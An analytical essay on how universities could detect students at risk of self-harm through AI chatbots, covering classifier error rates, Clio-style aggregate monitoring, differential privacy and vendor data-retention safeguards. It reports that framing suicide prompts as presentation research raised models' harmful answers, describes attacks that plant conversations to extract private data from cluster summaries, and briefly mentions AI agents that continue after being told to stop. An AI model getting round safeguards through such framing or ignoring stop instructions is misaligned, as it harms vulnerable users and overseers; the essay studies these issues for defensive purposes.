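The software may flag an essay on *Hamlet* and miss a student in danger who presents a question as research. Stamatis and colleagues sent several models prompts about suicide and self-harm, then added that the request was for a presentation. The share of potentially harmful answers rose from 12.7% to 58.1% for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, and from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1, but fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. They used the models through APIs without any product safeguards, as a university might if it built a chatbot quickly.

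There is little evidence on languages other than English. OpenAI advertises support for more than 50 languages in ChatGPT Edu, but Nelson and colleagues tested only English. They note that language models often transfer well between languages, which is plausible. However, slang and euphemisms for suicide differ between languages and may transfer less well. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) provides a test in Chinese, though its material comes from group chats between people. A campus with many international students should ask the vendor for results in the languages those students use.

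### Why most flags may be false

If OpenAI's 0.15% figure applies to a university where 40,000 people use the chatbot each week, 60 of them are at risk and 39,940 are not. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 54 true flags and about 399 false ones. Its positive predictive value would be 54 divided by 453, or about 12%, so roughly seven of every eight flags would concern somebody who is not at risk. The classifier would also miss six people who are at risk.

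Catching all 60 would raise the positive predictive value only to about 13%. Wrongly flagging just 0.1% of harmless users, also an illustrative rate, would leave about 40 false flags and raise the value to about 57%. When a danger is this rare, false flags among the many harmless users matter far more than the last few percentage points of sensitivity.

The table compares these illustrative rates with rates that Stamatis, Nelson and their colleagues measured. The lower rows are rough because they apply error rates for messages or conversations to users.

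| Error rates | People at risk caught | Others wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 90% | 1% | 54 | 399 | 12% |
| Illustrative, fewer wrong flags | 90% | 0.1% | 54 | 40 | 57% |
| Judge in the Ash audit | 100% | 0.84% | 60 | 336 | 15% |
| Verily filter, simulated messages | 99.0% | 0.8% | 59 | 320 | 16% |
| OpenAI moderation model, simulated messages | 41.9% | 0.1% | 25 | 40 | 39% |
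| Verily filter, NVIDIA's messages | 98.2% | 14.1% | 59 | 5,632 | 1% |

The illustrative 1% is therefore fairly realistic. The OpenAI model has the highest positive predictive value of the measured systems, but it achieves this by missing more than half of the people at risk.

A classifier that checks every message also wrongly flags a larger share of students than of messages. If it flags 1% of harmless messages, a student who sends 50 of them in a week has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. They won't be entirely so, because one student's messages tend to resemble each other, but the rate per student will still be well above 1%. A university should therefore ask vendors for error rates per user per week.

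If a university's reviewers spend 15 minutes on each flag, 453 flags a week take about 113 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs, while 94 flags take about 24 hours. But flags also arrive at night and at weekends, and keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. Better software would spare many students a mistaken enquiry, but it wouldn't by itself make a fast response cheap. Several campuses, such as those of California State University, could share a night team.

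Slingshot had the same difficulty in its audit. In September 2025 the researchers sent clinicians any conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings and that the classifier had missed. The clinicians received 276 conversations, more than they could keep reviewing, and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of them. For the December sample the researchers required three flags out of four, and the clinicians received 68 conversations, of which 33 were false alarms. The new threshold would still have caught the three September cases in which the user got no crisis resources, but the researchers chose it because of how much the clinicians could read.

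### Whether the vendor should be the detector

One argument for having the vendor detect harm is that it already has the text, and sometimes nobody else has any sign of danger. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Staff at a university that has promised not to look at chats would be equally unaware of a student who confided only in a chatbot.

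The vendor also has the tools and scale to detect harm. OpenAI can run expensive models over ambiguous conversations, and more than 170 clinicians helped with its 2025 work. Above all, it sees enough cases to learn from. A university with 60 at-risk users a week would need months to learn whether a new threshold was missing people, while OpenAI sees more than a million at-risk users a week. OpenAI's detection also covers the personal accounts that most students use.

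One objection is that the vendor knows little beyond what the student typed. It doesn't know whether the student has stopped attending classes, whether a roommate has already called the counselling centre, or whether the alarming paragraph belongs to a dissertation on suicide prevention. It probably doesn't know which counsellor is on duty either, so it offers a national helpline, which may not be what a lonely student needs. Yusen Zhai and Laura Shannonhouse, professors who train therapists, argue in *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires* (Tampa Bay Times, 2026) that someone who gets a link to a crisis line may feel "handed off and abandoned". They give no evidence of how often this happens, and for some students the link will be the only help available at three in the morning.

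Local knowledge would also make the flags more reliable. Suppose campus staff are already worried about 1,000 students, 100 of whom really are at risk. The illustrative classifier, whose flags were right 12% of the time across the whole campus, would flag 90 of the 100 at-risk students and nine of the other 900. Its flags would then be right 91% of the time, a bigger gain than any plausible improvement in the software would bring.

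The vendor is therefore better at detecting harm, while the university is better placed to judge what a flag means and to send someone. Connecting the two is difficult. The university could give the vendor a list of the students it worries about, but that would hand an AI company some of the most sensitive information on campus. Or the vendor could send safety signals to the university, if students knew about this in advance.

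## Monitoring groups instead of individuals

A safety signal still includes a student's name. A university that would rather not receive names could instead use aggregate monitoring, which studies patterns across many conversations without showing analysts any single one. The university could then learn whether distress is rising on campus, when it rises, and what students are distressed about.

Anonymised logs are different, because anyone who holds them can read whole conversations with only the names missing. The text often identifies the writer. A student who mentions being the only first-year cellist in her hall has identified herself to everyone who lives there. WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, is a log of this kind. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that it once contained several sensitive chats that are no longer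 there.

Usage statistics, such as CU Boulder's message counts, leave out the content of conversations. They can also describe individuals, whereas aggregate monitoring is not supposed to reveal anything about a particular person.

### How Clio groups conversations

The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Suppose a student tells Claude that she has failed her organic chemistry exam and sees no point in going on. Clio first extracts "facets", or features of the conversation such as its language, length and topic (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). Ordinary code can count the turns, but a language model has to describe the topic. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out private details, so the summary might read "the user expresses hopelessness after failing an exam".

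Clio then turns each summary into an embedding and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. A large run can produce thousands of clusters. Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Finally, another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

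Analysts browse the remaining clusters on a map or in a hierarchy that runs from broad subjects to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a university could afford to do this every week.

### Accuracy and leftover private information

To measure accuracy, the researchers needed conversations whose subjects they already knew, so they had Claude write 19,476 of them in 15 languages on 20 subjects. Clio put 94% under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's reluctance to write about such things made the second set less realistic, and some of its categories overlapped. The lower figure is still the better guide for a university that wants to track despair.

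Staff also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out a topic. If a student mentioned wanting to die halfway through three hours of help with statistics, that remark could be missing from the figures, although incomplete summaries usually kept the more harmful requests.

To measure privacy, the researchers had a model rate text from 5 (entirely general) down to 1 (identifies an individual), and counted ratings of 1 and 2 as failures. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations failed, compared with about 1.5% of the first summaries. No cluster description scored 3 or below. The researchers also tested the rating model on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details. It classified 98% correctly, but this mostly shows that the model recognises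 private details when someone has inserted them openly.

The scale would also need to change for a campus. Anthropic accepts a rating of 3, which covers text that narrows the writer down to a few thousand people. On a campus of 40,000, a mention of the veterinary school might narrow the writer down to a few hundred.

Mistakes in the categories are harder to find than in ordinary research because nobody can go back to the conversations. Anthropic had this problem in 2026 when it let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company withheld one whole set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. A university that asks "What is this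 student distressed about?" should offer "nothing" as an answer, because a model that must name a problem in every conversation will do so even when there is none.

### Safety investigations that lead back to accounts

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, with much weaker privacy protections. According to Tamkin and colleagues, these safety runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that results can be linked to accounts and calls this "a different version of Clio". Only a few authorised staff may see the results.

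The safety version of Clio has found abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts sent requests for search-engine keywords on the same subject. Each request was harmless, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. Clio also found coordinated accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. A designated reviewer examined the suspicious clusters, and Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

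Clio has also helped Anthropic look for problems nobody had thought to test for. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, staff ran Clio on conversations that used this ability to see what people were doing. They did the same with political conversations before that year's American elections, and removed some accounts that were producing campaign material.

The use most relevant to a university is checking other classifiers. The researchers had Claude score 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had missed translations of sexually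 explicit text. A university could use the same method to discover that a large share of its self-harm flags came from essays on *Hamlet*, without reading them.

Monitoring groups gives users less privacy when the results can be linked to their accounts. In a research run, the student who failed chemistry contributes to a pattern, but the analyst can't trace the pattern back to her. In a safety run, the analyst uses the pattern to decide whose account to open. Both runs use the same grouping technique, so students learn little from hearing that their university does "only aggregate analysis" unless it also says whether anyone can trace a cluster back to its members.

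It should also ask which traffic the vendor includes. Anthropic's published studies leave out its business customers, but its safety runs cover some API traffic. Those runs could include a chatbot that a university built on Claude, unless the university had a zero-data-retention agreement.

### Attacks on the summaries

A cluster description can reveal personal details even when it isn't linked to accounts. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations and then clustered them. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, they revealed a planted string for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped the leaks, but the minimum size also removed 22 of the 54 clusters. The deletion rules included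 patterns for the planted strings, so they would probably work less well on the identifying details that real students write. Mehta recommends higher minimums for sensitive subjects such as mental health.

Clio does not quote users, so Annamalai and colleagues had to attack it more actively. They built a local copy and gave it public conversations mixed with invented medical ones. Their attacker knows a few facts about a target and adds conversations designed to land in the target's cluster and make the summarising model disclose what the target wrote. When the copy ran on Claude models, an attacker who knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from the same facts without Clio's output. With another company's models, the attack succeeded in up to 81% of cases.

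Those tests used about 1,000 conversations. With 100,000, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease from the Claude version in only 2% of cases, but could be certain of the answer in those cases. In one test, the attack had extracted diseases from 163 clusters across the different models. The automated privacy check rejected none of these clusters and gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, often on the grounds that age, gender and symptoms are common details.

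Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It argues in its appendix that the attack is impractical against the real system. An attacker would not know the sampling dates in advance, the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic, and staff review the descriptions before release. The company also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with the clusters from the 2026 studies, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance.

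Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for millions of conversations from around the world. It would be much weaker on a campus. A roommate there may know the target's age, gender and symptoms, has an account on the same system, and can guess that the university will look at the weeks before examinations. The roommate would still need to see the cluster descriptions, so a university could remove most of this risk by showing the descriptions only to a few counselling managers.

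Simple arithmetic on group statistics can also expose an individual. In Anthropic's example, if 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. A campus report that broke hopelessness down by department and year could single out a student in the same way.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a program releases. Let M be the program, x a set of conversations, and x′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible outputs,

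Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and delta (δ) is a very small allowance for failure. When ε is 0.1, the student's conversation can make any given output at most about 1.1 times as likely. When ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which protects her very little. Programs usually meet the limit by adding random noise to their counts, and a smaller ε requires more noise. The ε values of separate reports add up, so ten reports about the same people at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1.

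*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to chatbot logs at Google. The system chooses cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the cluster's description using only the most frequent keywords. Because that model never receives the conversations, it can't repeat private sentences from them, even if an attacker instructs it to.

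The protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those of a simplified Clio on the same public conversations. With the loosest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics and produced about 3,700 clusters. With the strictest, it covered 8% and produced about 300. Even the strictest setting was not very strict, because its total ε was about 5, counting the step that builds the keyword list.

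AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because Urania's were more focused. But when the judges scored the descriptions separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is weak evidence that Urania's descriptions are good.

Noise reduces accuracy less in a very large dataset, since an amount that would swamp a count of 50 hardly affects a count of 50,000. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. It kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and still obtained roughly 800 clusters, each with at least 50 conversations. However, the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests.

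A university has far fewer conversations, so it would do better to settle its questions in advance. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns analysts' questions into the columns of a table, then releases an artificial table with approximately the same patterns as the real one. A university could use columns for time of day and mood to ask about hopelessness late at night. In a test at ε = 1, an AI agent that saw only SHIP's output answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% for Urania's output. The test favours SHIP because it was designed for such questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration, but most of a university's needs would favour SHIP too.

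Differential privacy also made the planted-conversation attack less successful. Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on a version of Urania with ε = 25, a looser privacy setting than they would recommend. When the attacker was confident enough to name a disease, the answer was right in only 15% to 51% of cases, depending on the model, down from 100%. At ε = 50, the attacker's answers were still always right with one of the models.

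In all these figures, Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation rather than a person. If a student writes about suicide every night for a month, her total influence on the output can be much larger than the limit ε sets for one conversation. A campus tool could fix this by counting each student at most once in each report.

### A rise in hopelessness before examinations

Suppose a campus tool reports that 400 students expressed hopelessness late at night in the week before exams, up from 200 in an ordinary week. If the tool counts each student once a week and uses ε = 0.1, the noise added to protect privacy has a standard deviation of about 14 in each figure, so a rise of 200 stands out clearly. Fifteen weekly reports would bring the total ε for a student to 1.5.

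Errors in the classifier are a bigger problem. The illustrative classifier used earlier produced 453 flags a week, of which only 54 were true. If the number of students at risk doubled from 60 to 120, the total would rise only to about 507. If the total doubled, a more likely explanation would be that more students were making harmless complaints such as "chemistry is killing me", because the rate of false flags would only have to rise from 1% to about 2.1%. Before relying on the trend, the university should test the classifier on exam-season messages from volunteers and check whether more students were simply awake and using the chatbot.

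If the rise looks real, the university can act without knowing any names. It can keep the counselling centre open late in those two weeks, or shift staff hours there from quieter months. If it built the chatbot, it can change the system prompt so that the chatbot directly asks students who express hopelessness whether they are safe and gives them the number of the campus night line. If it licensed the chatbot, it may have to ask the vendor to make this change. It can also check whether too many examinations fall in the same few days. These measures do little harm if the alarm is false.

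But the university still cannot identify a student who is planning suicide tonight. The counselling centre knows that about 400 students sounded hopeless, but not whom to call. Her conversations may not even appear in a group that Clio reports. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find rare single cases, however serious, because it reports only what many conversations have in common. If 60 students at risk wrote about 30 different troubles, the groups would average two students each, and Clio would drop groups that small.

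### Why the guarantee also prevents a rescue

More computing power or better models would not remove this limit. Differential privacy restricts how far any output, including an alarm about one student, can depend on what that student wrote. Suppose the alarm sounds with probability p if the data include her message about wanting to die, and with probability q if they do not. Ignoring the tiny δ, p can be at most e^ε × q. The same limit applies to the alarm staying silent, so 1 − q can be at most e^ε × (1 − p). If the alarm sounds 90% of the time when she has written the message, q must be at least 0.9/e^ε and also at least 1 − 0.1 × e^ε. The last column of the table gives the larger of these two values.

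| ε | Most that one student's message can multiply the chance of an alarm | Lowest possible false-alarm rate if the alarm catches 90% of real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 89% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.6% |

The illustrative classifier catches 90% of students at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which would require an ε of at least 4.5. At that level, someone who saw the output could learn a great deal about an individual. A rescuer needs to learn that much, but the guarantee is meant to prevent it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues leave searches for individual records out of their system, calling them "inherently less compatible with privacy".

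Large groups remain visible because their members' small effects add up. For 200 students the limit is e^(200ε), which is almost 500 million at ε = 0.1, so the output can change a great deal when all 200 begin to despair. The university can therefore notice the bad week while the same guarantee hides each student.

Clio has no such theorem, but the same conflict arises there, and Anthropic dealt with it by running two versions. A university could likewise run a classifier that flags individual students and a separate aggregate tool for planning. It would have to tell students about both, because the guarantee on the aggregate reports would not cover the classifier's flags.

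## Safety checks that keep the text from the vendor's staff

A classifier can compare a student's Friday messages with her Monday messages only if someone has kept the Monday ones. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about who should keep such text and who should be able to read it. They were mainly worried about hackers and AI agents that exceed their instructions, but the systems they designed also affect who can read a student's conversation.

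### The dispute over retention

Some customers could keep human readers away from their text long before this. In 2023, Microsoft stored prompts and answers from its Azure OpenAI service for up to 30 days, and its employees reviewed those that its software flagged, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023). Customers could apply for an exemption. If Microsoft approved the request and the customer switched off abuse monitoring, Microsoft didn't store the prompts and answers, and its employees didn't read them. Microsoft still offers exemptions, but only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. A large university could well qualify.

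Zero data retention had a similar effect at other vendors. A classifier could check each request as it arrived, but the vendor had nothing to review afterwards.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Prompts and answers now had to stay on a server for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which could include a university that had built its own chatbot on Claude. It changed nothing for consumer accounts or Anthropic's chat product for companies, because Anthropic already kept those conversations. By default, Anthropic's employees can't open the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when software flags a conversation, and a log that they can't alter records every access.

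Customers who use Claude through a cloud company may have different reviewers. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models from several vendors, the retained text stays with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS staff may review flagged Fable conversations, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models because of a US export-control directive (InfoQ, 2026). Customers that had already turned on data sharing for their whole account then had to restore zero retention themselves, and a university could easily overlook such a setting. Fable 5 is now generally available again.

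Anthropic made the rule because some attacks are invisible in any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. OpenAI accepts the same premise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Each question could come from an ordinary engineer, but together they may point to a planned attack.

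A detector needs some record of earlier sessions, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), but that doesn't mean the vendor must keep the text, or that anyone must keep all of it. The record could be a score or a short note, like the safety summaries that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. The full text is most useful later, when someone has to work out whether an alarm was right.

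Customers objected to the June rule. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies in regulated industries said that each additional firm holding their data meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts. Many also have rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Even a careful reviewer at Anthropic would not be authorized to read those. Universities hold similar material, including counselling notes and research data they have promised to protect.

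In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, but called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across sessions while letting eligible customers keep zero data retention. The Wall Street Journal read the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

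On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the retained text in their own cloud accounts. More than 100 customers, including banks, hospitals and retailers, helped develop it. Anthropic also offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable until the new system was ready.

Anthropic's public beta opened on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). OpenAI had planned to begin its own rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but there was no obvious public sign of either by early December. Anthropic's system is therefore the one customers can inspect, although OpenAI may still be testing its own privately.

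### How the two systems handle a conversation

When a student messages a university chatbot built on one of these vendors' APIs, the model still receives the message in readable form. The new systems deal with the copy that remains afterwards.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | On infrastructure the customer controls, or, in an option still in development, on OpenAI's servers in encrypted form | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
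| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, including for text on OpenAI's servers | The customer, if it chooses to manage them |
| What reads the stored text | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google for models they host |
| What the vendor's staff receive | The category and severity of an alert | None of the text, unless the customer shares it |
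| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" without prompts or answers |

OpenAI can act on an alert without seeing the conversation that caused it. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff use the alert's category to decide whether to enforce OpenAI's rules against the customer. The customer can investigate using its own records and may send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

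Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic and sends its findings to the customer's security team. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the team can collect a Safety Case from the university's cloud storage or through an API and load it into the software it already uses for security alerts. Abdullahi adds that the team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Somebody at the university is therefore expected to find the conversation text, which the Safety Case does not contain.

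The privacy protections in Anthropic's system are optional. According to its September announcement, customers opt in separately to storing text in their own account, managing the keys and fully automated review. If a university moved the text into its own storage but overlooked automated review, outside reviewers might still read it. Pogorelec describes the beta more simply, as a system in which neither Anthropic's nor the cloud provider's personnel can review the text. A university should confirm in its contract that it will get this setting.

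"Zero data retention" describes only what the vendor keeps, and the university may have to keep more than before. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports that customers using Fable and Mythos must hold prompts and answers on their own servers for 30 days. The Stack had reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, so the minimum period may depend on the contract. Either way, a university that used to discard each message after the chatbot answered it would need to start an archive. The text would be less exposed to Anthropic's reviewers but more exposed to campus administrators and to lawyers who subpoena the university.

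The university could avoid this by choosing a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can still use the company's earlier models with zero retention. A chatbot that explains statistics and finds library books probably doesn't need the most capable model, so the university may lose very little by using an earlier one.

Detecting harm across sessions also requires a way to link them. If the university removes all account information before forwarding messages, the vendor's software can't determine whether two requests came from the same student. The university could instead send a random code for each student and keep the list matching codes to names. The vendor could then notice a pattern without learning who the student was, and the university could look up the name.

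### Confidential computing and remote attestation

A customer who holds the encryption keys can protect stored text, but the machine that runs the classifier has to decrypt the text to check it, and whoever controls that machine could copy the decrypted text from memory.

Confidential computing shields data during this step. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts its contents with a key that stays inside the chip. The program running there can read the text, but an administrator who copies the memory from outside gets only encrypted data.

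The university also needs to know which program is in the protected area, and it can check this through remote attestation. Suppose the university runs a key server that holds the key to a month of student conversations. When the detection program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program's code, which changes if even one character of the code does. The key server sends the processor a random number, and the processor signs the number and the fingerprint together, using a secret key that only a genuine chip of that type has. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old signature.

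The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the version the university approved. If both checks succeed, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. An engineer with full control of the surrounding machine should not be able to read the conversations, and nobody can secretly substitute a program that saves them.

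Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A program that emailed every transcript to the vendor would still have a valid fingerprint, so somebody the university trusts has to read the code before approving it. That is feasible for ordinary code but much harder for the classifier inside, because nobody can reliably tell from a large neural network's numbers what it will flag. The university must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas, often by handling the hardware or measuring side effects such as timing.

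The alerts also reveal some information. With ten categories and four levels of severity, an alert can take only 40 forms, far too few to convey a transcript. But if the vendor could add categories at will, it could learn private facts one alert at a time, for instance by adding a category for pregnancy, so the university would need to approve the list of categories as well as the code.

OpenAI is working on these techniques. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, discussed them in a talk at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that they can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy alone. The abstract also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

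If the system wrongly flags the university's chatbot, staff at OpenAI can't reread the conversation to correct the mistake, so the university has to disclose a student's text or contest the flag without it. If the detector misses a student who later dies, the detector's engineers can't examine the failure unless somebody gives them the conversation. Each update also changes the software's fingerprint, so the university must either approve new versions without much checking, which weakens the guarantee, or run old software while it inspects each one properly.

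OpenAI doesn't mention confidential computing or attestation in its announcement of Private Safety Processing, nor does Anthropic in its announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Tetali's job makes it plausible that OpenAI will use them, and the missing white paper would be the natural place to explain how. Gogia considers the general design entirely feasible and says verification is the hard part. That seems right, since customers currently have to take OpenAI's word that no employee can see the text during the check.

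Anthropic's design makes part of its promise easier to verify. When the text is stored in the university's own cloud account, the university's audit log can show which service opened which files and when, but not what the service did with the text afterward.

### Whether the systems look for self-harm

Neither company mentions suicide or self-harm in its announcement. OpenAI's examples are people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as research, and an AI agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. Anthropic lists efforts to prepare cyberattacks or biological weapons, and evidence that someone is using stolen or leaked login details. Its list begins with "including", so the software might check for other dangers, but nothing suggests that self-harm is one of them.

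The omission makes sense because the vendors built these systems to catch people or agents misusing a powerful model. A student who writes that they no longer want to live, or that their partner beats them, isn't misusing the model. A threat against a roommate is closer to misuse, but neither company gives it as an example. A university should therefore assume that the cross-session checks don't cover most of the harms it worries about, unless the contract names those harms.

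The model would still offer the suicidal student help, as it was trained to do. Anthropic also runs real-time safety classifiers on all traffic, even for customers with zero retention. Those classifiers may or may not cover self-harm on an API account, and they check only the current request, so they would not take into account what she wrote last week.

Software that compares sessions could help with this. Suppose a student asks on Monday how to find a new home for her cat, on Wednesday how to end a lease early, and on Sunday for help with a letter thanking her parents for everything. A classifier would not flag any of these requests on its own. Together, they might mean that she is preparing to die, or that she is about to take a job in Japan. A detector that connected them would catch some at-risk students whom today's classifiers miss, but it would also alarm the families of students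 who were only moving abroad. Neither company has published error rates for its cross-session checks, even for the cyberattacks they were built to find.

A university that wants this kind of detection could run its own self-harm classifier over the archive that the new systems require it to keep. The vendors said this text would be stored for security, so the university would have to tell students that it was also using the text to judge their mental health.

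OpenAI and AWS make an exception to their retention promises for images of child sexual abuse. Even when a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible abuse material so that staff can review and report them, as American law requires. AWS may store and review a flagged image on Bedrock, block the request and file a report. So a promise that the vendor's staff will never see anything is too broad for any chatbot that accepts images. The exception doesn't help a student who writes that a relative abused her as a child, because the software checks only images.

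### Which university chatbots qualify

OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible API customers. Axios describes Private Safety Processing as a system for eligible enterprise and API customers, and says it doesn't cover consumer plans. Neither description mentions ChatGPT Edu. Zero retention is a poor fit for the ordinary Edu product because students expect to find last week's chats when they sign in. When OpenAI explained which accounts the New York Times preservation order did not affect, it listed Edu separately from API customers with zero retention.

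For now, a student using ChatGPT Edu should assume that OpenAI stores her conversations under the Edu terms and that Private Safety Processing doesn't apply. The version still in development might suit Edu better, since it would leave the chat history on OpenAI's servers and give the customer the keys. OpenAI has not announced plans to offer it for Edu, and doing so wouldn't affect most students, because they use free consumer accounts.

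Anthropic's system has a similar gap. In September, Anthropic planned to support Claude Enterprise, its chat product for organisations, along with its programming tool and several cloud services. By late November, Pogorelec's list of available services included Anthropic's developer platform and the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not Claude Enterprise. Neither list includes Claude for Education. Anthropic already keeps conversations from its enterprise chat product, and it probably does the same for the education version.

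The universities likely to benefit are those that build their own chatbots. But Anthropic's temporary zero retention covers customers' "own internal business applications", and it is unclear whether a chatbot for 40,000 students qualifies. On Bedrock, AWS will end the temporary arrangement on 31 December 2026 and then keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. Universities that rely on the arrangement have until then to find out where their students' text will go.

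### The university becomes the reviewer

Banks wanted their own employees to investigate flagged conversations. Banks already monitor staff for insider threats, and those staff know that their employer may read what they write at work. In a comment that Anthropic published, Wells Fargo welcomed keeping custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection. A university that has promised not to read conversations is in almost the opposite position, because once the vendor's staff can no longer open a flagged conversation, only the university can.

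Gogia makes the same point about companies, arguing that zero retention moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it. On a campus, moving that burden also affects trust, because a reviewer in the IT office may know a student's lecturers, use the same gym, or work for the institution that decides whether she graduates, while a reviewer at Anthropic will probably never meet her.

A student on a computer security course might ask the chatbot about a flaw in a web server on Monday and about remote access tools on Thursday. These questions are close to Houze's example of a possible cyberattack, but they are also ordinary homework. The university's security team would receive a Safety Case without any of the text. To find out whether the student is planning an attack, an analyst would open her recent conversations and could find, along with the homework, three nights of messages about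 a breakup and wanting to disappear.

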